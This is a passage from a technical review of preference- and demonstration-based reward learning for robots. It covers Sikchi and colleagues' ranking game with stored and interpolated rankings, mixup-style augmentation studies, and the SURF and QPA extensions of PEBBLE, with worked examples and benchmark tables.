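Unlike any earlier method, the ranking game came close to the expert on every robot. Its largest advantage was on Humanoid, the most complex robot, where the best earlier method scored 77.93. On the simpler robots it wasn't clearly better than f-IRL, which had the highest score on Walker, scored higher than both versions of the ranking game on Swimmer, and scored higher than PAL on Hopper and HalfCheetah. PAL's Hopper result is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

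The control suggests that L_k is not the main reason for the Humanoid result. With policy as leader, the adversarial loss scored 94.49 and L_k scored 96.84, both with standard deviations of about 3. DACfO, an earlier adversarial method, scored 19.31. Most of the improvement over DACfO on Humanoid therefore came from other parts of the training set-up, such as the update schedule and the cap on rewards.

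Changing the loss appears to have helped on Ant, where the score rose from 82.40 to 98.93 with PAL and from 78.06 to 93.21 with RAL. On Walker, PAL improved from 75.60 to 93.88, but RAL did slightly worse.

These results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the ranking-game runs also used the interpolated comparisons and the adversarial runs didn't. They also don't show what happens when adversarial rewards grow without limit, because the control kept the cap of ±10.

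The ranking game also learned in fewer environment steps than OPOLO, while the adversarial control was about as fast as the best earlier methods. Sikchi and colleagues think fitting fixed targets is easier than maximising a gap. When they also provided the expert's actions, their method was again among the fastest. These experiments used no human answers, so "sample-efficient" in their paper means needing few environment steps and few demonstrations.

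### Adding rankings of stored behaviour

If the expert's states are the only ones with a high target, a learner that never gets near them has little to guide it. Rankings of weaker behaviour can fill in some of the route. The algorithm adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = α × L_k(expert above learner) + (1 − α) × L_k(stored ranking).

The first term changes as the learner improves, while the stored ranking stays fixed. Sikchi and colleagues gave the stored ranking a weight of 0.3 and always placed the expert at the top.

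L_k assigns a target of k to the winner of each pair and 0 to the loser, so a mid-ranked trajectory gets k in some pairs and 0 in others. The squared loss is minimised when the trajectory's predicted reward equals the average of its targets. Suppose ten stored trajectories rank below an expert, with k = 10 and all pairs weighted equally. The worst trajectory loses all ten of its comparisons, so its average target is 0. The next wins once and averages 1, and so on up to 9 for the best stored trajectory and 10 for the expert. The loss therefore turns a ranking, which gives only an order, into an evenly spaced scale of rewards, even if the true differences in quality are very uneven.

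In a door-opening task, a stored attempt might reach the handle but fail to turn it. If that attempt is sixth from the bottom, its states have an average target of 5. The learner then gets some reward for reaching the handle in a similar way, even if it hasn't found the expert's exact route. Sikchi and colleagues distinguish stored rankings from interpolation, which only makes the reward easier to optimise. Stored rankings add information about behaviour that neither the learner nor the expert has shown.

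To get more out of the stored data, the method also cuts the trajectories into ten-step snippets. The model has to match a target for each snippet's total reward as well as for each state's reward.

Additional rankings can weaken the contrast between the expert and the learner. In the earlier example, a state that the expert visited 30% of the time and the learner 10% had a reward of 7.5. Suppose a stored trajectory with a target of 5 spends 20% of its time there, and all three are weighted equally. The best reward falls to (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.6 = 6.67. This can loosen the performance bound by lowering the effective value of k. Sikchi and colleagues expected better exploration to make up for this, and saw no loss of final performance in their experiments.

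With many rankings, fitting a target for every state doesn't guarantee that the average rewards are in the right order. In tests on randomly generated behaviours, L_k got almost every comparison right when there were many states, but made more mistakes as the number of rankings grew.

### Turning a pen and opening a door

Sikchi and colleagues tested stored rankings on two simulated manipulation tasks. In Pen, a robot hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and in Door, a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to open a door. Random attempts almost never succeed at either, so a learner that sees only the expert's states gets little useful feedback.

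None of the earlier methods for learning from observation solved the tasks, even with more expert data. The ranking game without stored rankings failed too. Its policies often dropped the pen and couldn't open the door.

The researchers then added ten stored trajectories for each task, sampled from the experience SAC had collected while learning the task from the true reward, and ranked them by that reward. With the extra data, the ranking game reached near-expert performance on both tasks.

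No person produced these rankings, although Microsoft Research's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* describes them as "expert-annotated". Human ranking might be practical, since sorting ten trajectories takes as few as 22 yes-or-no comparisons. Getting the trajectories would be harder. The experiment used attempts of varying quality from an agent that had trained on the task with the true reward. Without a known reward, someone would have to produce useful partial successes another way.

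The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven, because they received only expert data. T-REX is a fairer comparison because, when given the stored ranking with the expert at the top, it had similar information to the ranking game. It still didn't get close to the expert's performance. It also failed when it learned from 10, 20 or 50 samples of stored behaviour without the expert.

The most likely reason is that T-REX never updates its reward, so the policy can keep exploiting any mistake in that reward. In the ranking game, the states that the learner visits become examples of worse behaviour in the next round, so their reward falls unless the expert or good stored trajectories visit them too. But the two methods also use different losses, so the result doesn't prove that the updates made the difference.

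### Do 60% wrong labels really do no harm?

Sikchi and colleagues report that the ranking game still reached near-expert performance on the Door task with 60% noise in the stored preferences. In Brown and colleagues' T-REX experiments, performance on Hopper stayed good only until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The 60% figure is surprising, because when more than half the comparisons in a ranking are reversed, most of them favour the worse behaviour.

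Its meaning depends on how the researchers added the noise. Their paper says only that they "flip x% of trajectory snippet at random", which leaves at least three possibilities:

- **They reversed 60% of all comparisons.** With ten stored trajectories and k = 10, the average target would be 6 for the worst trajectory, 4.2 for the best and 4 for the expert. The stored ranking would then be slightly upside down.
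- **They replaced 60% of the labels with coin flips.** Half of those would still be right by chance, so only 30% of all labels would be wrong. The average targets would run from 3 for the worst trajectory to 6.6 for the best and 7 for the expert, which is the correct order with smaller gaps.
- **They changed only the labels of the ten-step snippets.** The targets for individual states might then have stayed correct.

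Under the second or third possibility, the ranking still contains plenty of correct information, so the result is much less remarkable. The test is also not directly comparable with the T-REX test, which swapped only neighbouring demonstrations.

Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the method tolerates noise because the preferences only shape the reward and the expert remains optimal. The part of the loss that ranks the expert above the learner has a weight of 0.7 and contains no noise, so bad labels can't easily outweigh it. This would explain why wrong rankings do little harm, but not why they help on Door, where the ranking game failed without any stored rankings.

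A plausible explanation is that the stored behaviour helps whatever its order. Even with 60% of the comparisons reversed, the stored trajectories all have average targets between 4.2 and 6, while the learner's own behaviour has a target of 0. The reward therefore draws the learner towards any state in the stored data. Since the data come from an agent that was learning to open the door, many of those states are probably steps towards opening it. The automatic labels used by Ibarz and colleagues may have helped for the same reason.

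Giving every stored trajectory the same target would test this explanation. If the learner still opened the door, the ranking would have contributed little beyond determining which behaviour to store. Until someone runs that test, the noise result is weak evidence that the method can cope with unreliable human judges, especially as it covers only one task. Sikchi and colleagues themselves list noisy preferences as a limitation that their method cannot handle.

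### Later ways to combine or simplify the data

Gao and colleagues criticise AILP, a 2023 method that trains one reward model with both GAIL's classifier loss and a preference loss, because the two losses may conflict. The ranking game uses the same loss for both kinds of data, but this doesn't remove every conflict. When the learner becomes as good as the best stored trajectory, the same states have a target of 0 when they appear in the learner's behaviour and about 9 when they appear in stored behaviour.

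*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to narrow down the set of plausible policies, then asks an expert to compare pairs of trajectories during training. It analyses how much the demonstrations reduce the return the agent loses while learning from these comparisons. The analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that the features the preferences depend on are known.

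Xu and colleagues take the idea of fixed targets even further for learning entirely from stored comparisons. They label each step of a winning clip +1 and each step of a losing clip −1. If the same step appears in three winning clips and one losing clip, its labels average 0.5. The L_k optimum for visitations of 0.3 and 0.1 is also 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is equivalent to 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

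Xu and colleagues tested this on nine standard datasets for three simulated robots. They simulated the preferences by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true rewards of 20-step clips. Summed over the datasets, the binary labels scored 587, compared with 506 for an ordinary reward model and 765 for the true reward. Nearly all of the gap to the true reward came from the datasets without expert behaviour. On the three that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, the binary labels scored 300 in total and the true reward 297. In such data, a +1 label may mainly mark the expert's clips, which would make the method close to imitation. The ordinary reward model beat the binary labels on two of the three datasets that contained only mediocre behaviour, Hopper (43 against 36) and Walker (59 against 50).

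## Synthetic rankings from interpolated trajectories

On the running tasks, the ranking game had one expert trajectory and no stored rankings. To give the reward model more training data, Sikchi and colleagues generated synthetic trajectories by averaging the learner's trajectory with the expert's in several proportions. They ranked each average higher the more weight it gave the expert. This needs no human feedback or extra environment steps, but nobody checks whether the synthetic trajectories are ranked correctly.

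### Averaging two trajectories

The procedure starts from any pair of behaviours with a known order, usually the expert above the current learner:

1. The algorithm draws one trajectory from the worse behaviour and one from the better. Both have the same length, because it has already padded shorter attempts with the end state.
2. It picks a weight α between 0 and 1. At each time step, it computes (1 − α) × the worse trajectory's state + α × the better trajectory's state.
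3. It gives every step of the averaged trajectory a reward target of αk, where k is the target for the better trajectory.
4. It repeats this for several values of α and fits the reward model to the real and averaged trajectories together, using the squared difference between reward and target.

With α = 0, the average is the worse trajectory and the target is 0. With α = 1, it is the better trajectory and the target is k. L_k is therefore the special case that uses only these two values of α. The paper calls the weight λ, and a larger λ means closer to the better trajectory in its ranking but closer to the worse one in its formula.

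Averaging trajectories step by step can produce behaviour that could not happen in the simulator, but the reward model still trains on it. If the learner and the expert run with the same gait but half a stride apart, a leg at +30° in one trajectory is at −30° in the other. Their equal average puts the leg at 0° at every step, so the robot appears to glide forward without moving its legs. If the learner falls over after 300 of 1,000 steps, the other 700 averages blend the expert's running with an artificial state that marks the end of the attempt.

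### From one comparison to 21

Placing P averages between the two original behaviours gives P + 2 ranked behaviours and (P + 2)(P + 1)/2 pairs. Sikchi and colleagues used five averages, which gives seven behaviours and 21 pairs, 20 of them new. The number of pairs grows roughly with P², and storing them all would take a lot of memory.

Fixed targets avoid this computation. As with the stored rankings, only the average of a behaviour's targets across its comparisons matters. For the middle one of the seven, this average is k/2. The algorithm therefore needs only one target for each behaviour, and the amount of computation grows with P.

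Once the targets are fixed numbers, they don't have to be evenly spaced. The main experiments used an exponential curve instead of αk:

k_α = k(1 − e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−1)).

The table compares the two for k = 10 and five evenly spaced averages.

| Weight on the better trajectory, α | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear target, αk | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
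| Exponential target | 0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 10 |

The exponential targets rise fastest close to the learner. They increase by 2.4 over the first sixth of the way to the expert and by 1.1 over the last sixth, so the learner gets the largest incentive for improvements closest to its current behaviour.

### An example where the ranking is right

Suppose a state is a single number and the true reward equals the state. The worse trajectory is (0, 1, 2), with a return of 3, and the better one is (2, 4, 6), with a return of 12. Their equal average is (1, 2.5, 4), with a return of 7.5. This lies between 3 and 12, so the synthetic ranking is correct. With k = 10, the averaged trajectory's linear target is 5 per step.

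The targets don't match the true rewards. The average's three steps have true rewards of 1, 2.5 and 4, but each has a target of 5. The targets are useful when different trajectories contain the same state, because the best reward for that state then depends on all of their targets. The number 4 occurs in the better trajectory with a target of 10 and in the average with a target of 5, so its best reward is 7.5. The table gives the best reward for every state, assuming that the model can fit each one separately.

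| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the average | 0 | 0 | 5 | no data | 10 | 10 |
| With the average | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Without the average, an agent in state 0 gains nothing by moving to state 1, and an agent in state 4 gains nothing by moving to state 6. With the average added, the agent gains from both moves.

### An example where it is wrong

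Suppose a robot has to drive past a pillar. The worse trajectory passes it slowly, two metres to the left, and the better one passes it quickly, two metres to the right. The equally weighted average of the two drives into the pillar. This is worse than either real trajectory, but its target is 5, which is higher than the target of 0 for the safe route on the left. The learned reward therefore rises as the robot turns from that route towards the pillar.

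Continued training should correct some of this error, but only after the robot has crashed. If the learner starts hitting the pillar, those states become part of its own behaviour and receive a target of 0. The next averages then lie between the pillar and the expert's route. A reward model trained once and then frozen, as in T-REX, would not be corrected this way, so interpolation looks riskier there.

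### When the order is guaranteed

Sikchi and colleagues point out that the synthetic order is correct if the true reward is linear in the numbers that the algorithm averages. The return of an average is then the same average of the two returns:

return of the average = (1 − α) × worse return + α × better return.

If the reward is linear, an interpolated trajectory's reward rises steadily with α, as long as the original pair is in the right order. If the learner has overtaken the expert, all 21 pairs are ranked wrongly. The algorithm could average features such as speed or distance to a target instead of raw states. This makes linearity more plausible, but someone has to choose the features.

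If the reward is curved, an average of two trajectories can be worse than both, as in the pillar example, or better than both. For example, a robot arm might lose reward in proportion to its distance from a cup. One attempt ends 3 cm to the left of the cup and a better one ends 1 cm to the right. An average with α = 0.75 ends exactly at the cup, because 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. It is better than both attempts, but the algorithm ranks it below the second.

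The running benchmarks are a fairly easy case for interpolation. Their main objective is forward speed, which is usually one of the state variables, so much of the true reward is linear in the state. Good results on these benchmarks don't show that interpolation would work for tasks with obstacles, or for tasks where success depends on touching an object in the right place.

The 20 new pairs rule out no linear rewards that the original pair had not already ruled out. As the geometric argument for D-REX shows, a comparison confines the weights of a linear reward to one side of a plane. The difference between two averages is a scaled-down copy of the difference between the original trajectories, so comparing the averages produces the same plane. The new pairs therefore constrain only nonlinear rewards, for which their rankings are not guaranteed to be correct.

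For a neural network, which can represent nonlinear rewards, the synthetic pairs act as an assumption that reward rises steadily from the worse trajectory to the better one. That assumption may well be sensible, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wants. Counting 21 comparisons instead of the original one therefore greatly overstates that evidence.

### Mixup and a smoother reward

Sikchi and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on every synthetic ranking being true. They describe their method as *mixup* applied to trajectories. Hongyi Zhang and co-workers introduced mixup in 2017 for image classifiers. It trains the classifier on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged using the same weights. A blend of 70% cat photo and 30% dog photo gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". This makes the network's output less likely to change abruptly between training examples,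 and it often improves accuracy on new images.

A policy is easier to optimise when the learned reward changes gradually between states. If the reward is near 0 everywhere around the learner and jumps to 10 close to the expert, small changes to the policy make no difference to its score, so the optimiser gets little information about how to improve it. In a small example from Sikchi and colleagues, the interpolated reward slopes smoothly between the learner's and the expert's states, unlike the reward from GAIL. Interpolation is meant to reduce the ε_π term in their performance bound, which is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best possible return under the learned reward.

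This is the more convincing of the two arguments. A slope can be useful even if its height is wrong, as long as it leads somewhere good. But the argument doesn't apply to the pillar example, where the slope leads into the obstacle.

The exponential targets also introduce a bias. Suppose the expert passes the pillar on each side half the time, and the learner does the same. With linear targets, the best reward is 5 on both routes and at the pillar, so the learner has no reason to change. With exponential targets, it is about 5.5 on the two routes but 6.2 at the pillar, because the curve gives averaged trajectories more than their proportional share. A policy that fully maximised this reward would crash. The problem disappears if the expert always takes one route and the learner follows it exactly. This is closer to the actual experiments, which used a single expert trajectory. Nothing in the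 running results suggests that the bias did much harm there.

### What the ablations found

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a method to see how much that component contributes. Sikchi and colleagues report several ablations for interpolation, mostly as learning curves without numerical scores.

PAL, the version with the policy as leader, learned in fewer environment steps with the averaged trajectories than without them, and its performance varied less during training. Every other setting was the same in both cases. This is the most direct evidence that interpolation helps, but it covers only PAL.

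**Other ways to smooth the reward.** They also replaced interpolation in PAL with three alternatives:

- Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the reward network.
- Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input.
- State-level mixup, which averages random states from the two behaviours without matching their time steps.

Trajectory interpolation was faster and more stable than all three. State-level mixup also averages states and targets, so if smoothing were all that mattered, the two methods should have performed about equally. Trajectory interpolation may have done better because it matches time steps, which pairs states that are more alike. For instance, every attempt begins in a similar position, so averages of early states are fairly realistic, whereas random pairing may average a standing robot with one in full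 stride.

Targets that rise fastest near the learner led to faster learning than linear ones, but making the curve too steep slowed learning again. RAL, the version with the reward as leader, was less sensitive to the curve's shape. Sikchi and colleagues picked the curve from these experiments, but they used the same setting for all tasks.

A ranking restricts only the average reward of each behaviour, whereas the loss pulls the reward of every state towards a target. A perfect fit to the ranking would need a loss such as (average reward − k_α)², which lets training determine how much each state contributes. Sikchi and colleagues prove that their loss is always at least as large as this ideal loss, so making it small makes the ideal loss small too. The learned reward can still put behaviours in the wrong order, as it did in their tests on randomly generated behaviours. Those tests are only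 a rough guide to how well a reward model preserves the order of interpolated trajectories, which are closely related to each other.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude from these experiments that interpolated rankings and curved targets "contribute to relatively small improvements". They attribute most of the gain over earlier methods to the L_k loss, the range of the rewards and how often each player updates. This assessment deserves more weight than their general conclusion, which attributes the improved efficiency to "additional ranking". It also makes the comparison between L_k and the adversarial loss somewhat cleaner, because the interpolated data probably account for only a small part of L_k's advantage.

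Interpolation did not make the harder tasks solvable. The versions of the ranking game that failed to turn the pen or open the door already included it. This isn't surprising, because interpolating between a trajectory in which the hand drops the pen and one in which it turns the pen doesn't show how to keep hold of it.

The experiments don't test whether interpolation reduces the number of human answers either. Each interpolated trajectory was an average of an expert trajectory and a learner trajectory, the algorithm assumed the ranking of the two, and the version with stored rankings didn't use interpolation. Interpolation did reduce the number of environment steps. Someone could average two trajectories that a person had compared, but one mistaken answer would then produce 21 wrong pairs instead of one.

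### Interpolating transitions in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also applied mixup to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the aim is to get more training data from the same experience. They average two transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward, and the next state, to produce an artificial one. These studies show how much it matters which pieces of behaviour an algorithm averages, though they don't test reward learning.

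Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Transition*, averaged only consecutive transitions from the same trajectory. Neighbouring moments in a robot's movement are usually similar, so a point between them is likely to resemble something that really happened. They also trained a model of the environment to estimate how unrealistic the averages were, and used it to adjust how far the averages strayed from real transitions.

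After 200,000 environment steps, adding these averages to SAC raised the score in all four tasks: from 5,512 to 8,218 on HalfCheetah, from 1,415 to 2,688 on Walker, from 1,415 to 2,821 on Hopper, and from 1,029 to 2,767 on Ant. Each score is an average over four runs, and some varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,179 on Hopper. When Lin and colleagues averaged random pairs of transitions instead, performance got worse on most tasks, and learning on HalfCheetah was much slower than with no averaging.

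*Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) found the same pattern in offline reinforcement learning. It compared plain mixup of random transitions with two methods that average only neighbours. The temporal method uses the previous or next state in the same trajectory as the neighbour, while the spatial method uses the most similar state anywhere in the data. Both move a transition at most a fifth of the way towards its neighbour.

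They trained an existing algorithm, ANQ, on 10% of the data from 12 standard datasets, covering three simulated robots at four levels of quality. The table gives the sum of the three robots' normalised scores at each level.

| Recorded behaviour | No averaging | Plain mixup | Temporal neighbours | Spatial neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.8 | 7.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Mediocre | 148.3 | 154.9 | 199.8 | 205.2 |
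| A learner's whole history | 43.3 | 24.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| Mediocre and expert, mixed | 302.2 | 196.0 | 305.6 | 306.0 |
| All 12 datasets | 529.6 | 383.4 | 619.7 | 620.8 |

Averaging neighbours raised the total by about 17%, while plain mixup lowered it by 28%. Plain mixup did help on Walker's mediocre data, where it raised the score from 41.4 to 60.9, although the neighbour methods did better, at about 80. Nearly three quarters of the total loss came from the datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour. This is a concern for the ranking game, which deliberately blends an expert with something worse. Plain mixup in this test also typically moved a transition less than a fifth of the way towards its random partner, whereas the ranking game's averages cover the whole distance.

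A variant that averaged the policy network's internal representations of two states, instead of the states themselves, did even worse, scoring only 82.3 in total. The suggestion that the ranking game could average features instead of raw states therefore needs testing for each choice of features.

Gao, Zhao and Liu explain their results with an upper bound on the error in the artificial transitions. The bound grows with the distance between the real transition and the averaged one. Part of this error doesn't arise in the ranking game. In Gao, Zhao and Liu's method, an artificial transition pairs an action with a next state that may be physically impossible for it to produce, and the algorithm uses that pairing to estimate future reward. In the ranking game, Sikchi and colleagues' reward model scores one moment at a time and doesn't model what follows, and the policy still trains on real transitions.

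But distance should also matter for reward targets. If the true reward is smooth but curved, the largest possible error from interpolating it linearly between two states grows with the square of the distance between them. Synthetic rankings should therefore become more reliable during training, as the learner's behaviour gets closer to the expert's. Averaging each of the learner's states with the most similar expert state, instead of the one at the same time step, might reduce the error further, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

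### Less interpolation in robot demonstrations

In work on robot demonstrations, "interpolation" often means filling a gap between two pieces of a single movement. MimicGen, a system for generating demonstrations, cuts a recorded demonstration into subtasks and shifts each piece to fit a new arrangement of objects. The shifted pieces no longer meet, so it joins them with straight-line movements that no expert performed. MimicGen then runs the full movement in a simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds.

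Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced this filler in *MinInter*. For each new arrangement, their method adapts every available demonstration and chooses the one that needs the least filler, measured by changes in the position and rotation of the robot's hand. From ten expert demonstrations per task, they generated 1,000 successful ones for each of 26 variants of 12 simulated tasks, then trained policies to imitate them.

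The share of generated demonstrations that succeeded rose by 12.8 percentage points on average, and the policies' success rate rose by 4.8 points. But in one version of a task where the robot puts away a hammer, the share of successful demonstrations rose from 47.6% to 97.7%, and in a nut-assembly task, the policy's success rate rose from 53.3% to 74.0%. Gains were generally larger on tasks with many stages or precise contact between objects.

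This supports the general worry about invented movements, but it doesn't test reward learning or averaging two trajectories. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the filler. The demonstration that needs the least joining probably also had the original arrangement of objects most similar to the new one, so the expert's own movements may fit better too. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues would have to lengthen the filler while keeping the same demonstration.

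### Preferences between clean and mixed images

*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, comes closer to synthetic preferences. It creates each preference pair from one question, one correct answer and two versions of an image, the original and a copy in which patches from a different image replace part of the original. The model's own attention determines which patches to keep. Training makes the correct answer more probable given the original image than given the mixed one.

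The amount of mixing sets how large the gap should be. If λ is the share of the original image that remains, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(score with the clean image − score with the mixed image − (1 − λ)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and each score is proportional to the average log-probability of the words in the answer. A mixture that keeps 80% of the original calls for a gap of 0.2, and one that keeps 30% calls for 0.7. The ranking game's αk targets follow the same idea, since the proportions of a mixture determine how far its score should be from the original's.

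MergeMix's preference labels are safer than the ranking game's, though. A partly covered image rarely supports the correct answer better than the full one, so the mixed version can always be labelled the loser. The ranking game also has to assume that each average is better than the learner's real behaviour, and that assumption fails at the pillar. In this respect, MergeMix is more like D-REX, which makes worse examples by damaging good ones.

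The gains were small. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, adding the synthetic preferences to ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 66.31 to 66.40. Replacing the patch method with plain mixup lowered the average to 65.62. When Jin and colleagues trained with only half of the image data that the model normally processes, the synthetic preferences raised the average from 65.95 to 66.45, and plain mixup raised it to 66.08. For Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, the average rose from 63.66 to 64.07, but the score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 38.4 to 37.8. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance differences between training runs.

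## SURF and later methods: cropped, pseudo-labelled and generated preference pairs

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses only behaviour that the agent has shown, whereas interpolation creates new behaviour and requires an assumption about its quality. SURF crops clips that a teacher has already compared, and uses the reward model's own predictions to label clips that nobody has compared.

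### PEBBLE, the base system

SURF changes only how the reward model learns, so it needs another system to collect answers and train the policy. Park and colleagues used PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021. Like Christiano and colleagues' method, PEBBLE alternates between collecting comparisons and training the policy, but it has two additions.

The first is a period of exploration before anyone answers a question. The agent gets no task reward and trains to visit as wide a variety of states as possible. The initial clips therefore show a range of movements instead of an untrained robot's flailing.

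The second is relabelling. PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, which stores past experience and learns from it many times. Each stored step has a predicted reward that goes out of date when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all stored rewards after each update of the reward model. Otherwise, the policy would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards, which can make training unstable.

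PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three reward models, limits each predicted reward to between −1 and 1, and collects preference labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

### Cropping a labelled pair

Suppose a teacher has compared two 60-step clips. Each time SURF trains on that pair, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a piece of that length from each clip at separate random starting points, and keeps the teacher's label. Because the pieces are the same length, neither can be preferred just for having more steps.

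One answer allows 1,441 different crops, but they are far from independent. Every crop keeps at least three quarters of each clip, so most of them show nearly the same behaviour. T-REX also trains on pieces that inherit a label, but its pieces can be as short as a twentieth of the original attempt, so their labels are much more likely to be wrong.

A crop can still make the label wrong. Suppose a robot arm in clip A earns nothing for 50 steps and then opens a drawer, earning 0.9 points in each of the last ten steps. In clip B it moves steadily towards the handle and earns 0.1 points in each of 60 steps. The label favours A, which earns 9 points to B's 6. If the crop keeps only the first 45 steps of each clip, A earns nothing and B earns 4.5 points, but the label still favours A.

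Cropping cannot reverse a preference when the clips' total rewards differ by enough. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, removing up to 15 steps lowers A's total by at most 15, so A stays ahead if it led by more than that. Cropping also suits walking and running, where a good clip is usually good throughout. It is riskier when one brief event decides the comparison.

### Pseudo-labels and the confidence threshold

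The agent's stored experience contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could label. For each unlabelled pair, SURF takes the clip with the higher predicted return as the winner. This prediction is the pseudo-label, ŷ. SURF uses it only if the model's probability for that winner, p, is above a threshold τ. The loss is

ℓ(labelled pair, teacher's answer) + λ × 1[p > τ] × ℓ(unlabelled pair, ŷ),

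where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and 1[p > τ] equals 1 if p exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and used four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one in each training batch. The threshold was 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the others.

These thresholds are less strict than they look. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the predicted returns. Over 60 steps, that is an average difference of 0.08 per step, for rewards between −1 and 1. A small but consistent error in the predicted rewards can therefore produce a wrong label with high confidence.

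A high threshold also limits how much each pseudo-label can change the model. When the model assigns the label a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the difference in returns is 0.01, a fiftieth of the gradient from a human label on a pair the model rates at 0.5. Cropping can make the pseudo-label's gradient larger, because SURF predicts the label from the full clips but trains on cropped ones, for which the model may be less confident. Training then pushes the model towards the same preference on the cropped clips.

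### What SURF gained

The tests covered six robot-arm tasks and three simulated walking or running robots, with five training runs for each method. The arm tasks used between 400 and 10,000 preference answers, and the other robots used either 100 or 1,000. With the same number of answers, SURF did better than PEBBLE on every task. On four of the six arm tasks, it matched SAC trained on the true reward.

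The clearest saving was in a task where the arm opens a window. With 400 answers, SURF matched the performance of training on the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. Park and colleagues note that PEBBLE needed 2,500 answers in its original paper, about six times as many, though the ratio is approximate because that figure comes from a separate experiment. SURF also helped when the robots learned from images, and came close to the performance of training on the true reward in a walking task with 200 answers.

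Park and colleagues added pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE, separately and together, on a walking task with 100 answers. Pseudo-labels alone improved performance significantly. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The results were similar on the window task and on a hammering task with 10,000 answers. This is good evidence that both components contribute, although the results appear only as learning curves, without scores. SURF's clips were 60 steps long before cropping, compared with 50 for PEBBLE, so each answer may have covered slightly more behaviour.

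Pseudo-labels helped SURF, whereas Ibarz and colleagues gained little from training their Atari reward model on unlabelled frames. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 answers, when extra data helps the reward model most.

Multiplying the numbers in each state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 also helped, but less than cropping the clips did. Adding random noise to the states made performance worse. Cropping may work better because a cropped clip contains only states that really occurred.

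A scripted teacher gave all the answers and made no mistakes. This makes tests fast and repeatable, but it leaves out a serious risk for SURF, because one wrong answer would mislabel every crop of that pair and could spread to the pseudo-labels. Lee and co-workers' 2021 benchmark, B-Pref, includes simulated teachers that make mistakes. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that noisy labels can significantly degrade performance. They filter pseudo-labels for this reason, but they didn't test SURF with an unreliable teacher.

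### When a confident reward model is wrong

The threshold removes uncertain predictions, which are not always the wrong ones. Suppose the model has learned from its first 100 answers to reward leaning left instead of moving forward. Its error can then reinforce itself:

1. The model predicts a return 7 points higher for a slow clip with a lot of leaning than for a fast, upright one. Its confidence is 0.999, so the pair passes the threshold with the wrong label.
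2. Training on that label increases the predicted reward for leaning.
3. The gap also grows in other pairs, so more wrong labels pass the threshold.
4. The policy learns to lean, which fills the stored experience with more leaning.

A real label from the teacher can break this cycle. If the teacher prefers the fast clip, the gradient from that label is about 1,000 times as large as the gradient from the pseudo-label. But the teacher labels only the pairs that SURF selects, and SURF selects pairs on which its three models disagree. If all three have learned to reward leaning, SURF is unlikely to select this pair.

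SURF limits the harm from wrong pseudo-labels mainly by using a high threshold and by continuing to collect real answers during training. It also recalculates the pseudo-labels as the model changes, so early mistakes can be corrected. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance on the walking task. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled one instead of four also hurt slightly, perhaps because the model overfitted to its own pseudo-labels.

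### Twenty crops from each answer

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped pseudo-labels and focused on which pairs to ask about. They found that choosing pairs by disagreement often selects old clips of behaviour the agent no longer shows. An answer about such a clip may improve the reward model overall without helping the current policy. This could also help explain why active selection has done so little in other systems.

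Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- It asks about random pairs from the most recent attempts, usually the last ten.
- It draws half of the policy's training data from those recent attempts.
- It cuts 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from each labelled pair in a training batch. SURF cuts only one each time it uses a pair.

The table gives final results averaged over five runs, with equal numbers of scripted answers for the three methods. The first six rows are returns and the last three are success rates.

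| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running, 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running, 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
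| Unlocking a door, 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

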